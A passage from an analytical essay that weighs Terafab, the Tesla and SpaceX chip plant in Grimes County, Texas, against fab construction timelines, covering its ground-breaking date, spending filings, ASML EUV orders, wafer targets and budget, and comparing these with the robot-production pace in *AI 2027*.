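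On this timetable, a fab that a company decided to build in December 2027 would start volume production between October 2029 and February 2030. That is up to a year sooner than it would be by Wei's figures, but still about a year after robot production in *AI 2027* reaches a million a month. The fab would take longer if it used a new process or if its machines arrived late.

### When Terafab broke ground

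Terafab, the chip project of Tesla and SpaceX, is a test of how far money and impatience can speed up construction. Its main site is at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Some reports date the ground-breaking there to August 2026 and others to December, which is much more likely.

SpaceX representatives answered questions about the Terafab plant from county officials and residents on 5 August. In *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*, Graves (2026) called the plant "proposed" and reported that its state tax agreements were active. The next day the governor announced a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026).

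The August date comes from KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026), published a week later. That headline probably referred to the announcement, because *Riley Trennell says Terafab moves toward 3,000 jobs at Grimes County* (Walsh, 2026), published only five days before the KTRH article, reported that construction could begin within months.

On 3 December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed permits as its construction window opened. Crews may have cleared land earlier, but the start of December is the best available date for when construction began.

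According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, SpaceX's sworn schedule called for only $40 million of property on the site in 2026, about 0.2% of the first phase, with the heaviest spending in 2028–2037. SpaceX could still abandon the project at a cost of about $10 million.

### Terafab's plans and how far they have got

The finished Terafab campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, about 230 times the cleanroom in Blaschitz's example fab. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reported that the first stage was expected to use Intel's 14A process, though that doesn't mean a licence has been signed. Using Intel's process would save Terafab years of development, but its engineers would still have to get it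 working in a new building, with staff who had never run a fab together.

In October, Musk gave the third or fourth quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. He also said ASML and other toolmakers were speeding up deliveries. The target is 19 to 25 months from early December 2026. That is about the same as the rushed timetable's 20–24 months, but that timetable is for an experienced owner copying its own fab. The target would also be hard to meet if most of the spending begins in 2028, because a fab that opens that year has to pay for most of its machines before then.

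Terafab's first lithography machine is already late, although it is meant for a test line, a far smaller project than the plant in Grimes County. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* warned that the machine might sit idle while builders finished the facility. Reports in December gave an earlier delivery date. 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) reported that delivery had slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027 because the project was behind schedule. 快科技 attributed the delay to the unfinished test line and put the earliest pilot production in mid-2027. In this case, ASML could supply the machine before its customer was ready to install it.

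Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, which would cost about $40 billion at $400 million each. If ASML made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, Terafab would take nearly a quarter of its output from 2027 to 2030. People familiar with the matter told reporters that ASML had included almost none of these machines in its internal forecasts because it thought Musk's plan was too aggressive. ASML has good reason to be careful. Its caution means Musk's plan has so far done little to increase the world's supply of machines, though a large deposit might do more.

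吴 (2026) reported in *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* that Terafab is meant to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. At Patel's rates that would take about 190 EUV machines, so 100 would be enough only if each worked almost twice as fast as he assumes. The budget also looks small. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona. At that price, Terafab's logic capacity alone would cost $180 billion, compared with the $119 billion that capefearadvisors found in county filings for the full project.

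Musk also hopes that having everything on one site will cut the chip design and testing cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks. Making masks on site would save days or weeks per cycle, and packaging and testing chips there would save more. But a leading-edge wafer with 80 layers takes about 40 days to make even as a rush lot, so "a few weeks" is realistic only for simpler chips or for changes to the last few layers. Engineers can make some corrections that quickly by keeping half-finished wafers in stock and changing only the wiring on top.

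快科技 reported that Tesla has been negotiating for Intel to make its next generation of AI chips if Terafab isn't ready. The processors for Tesla's robots would then come from a company that already has working fabs.
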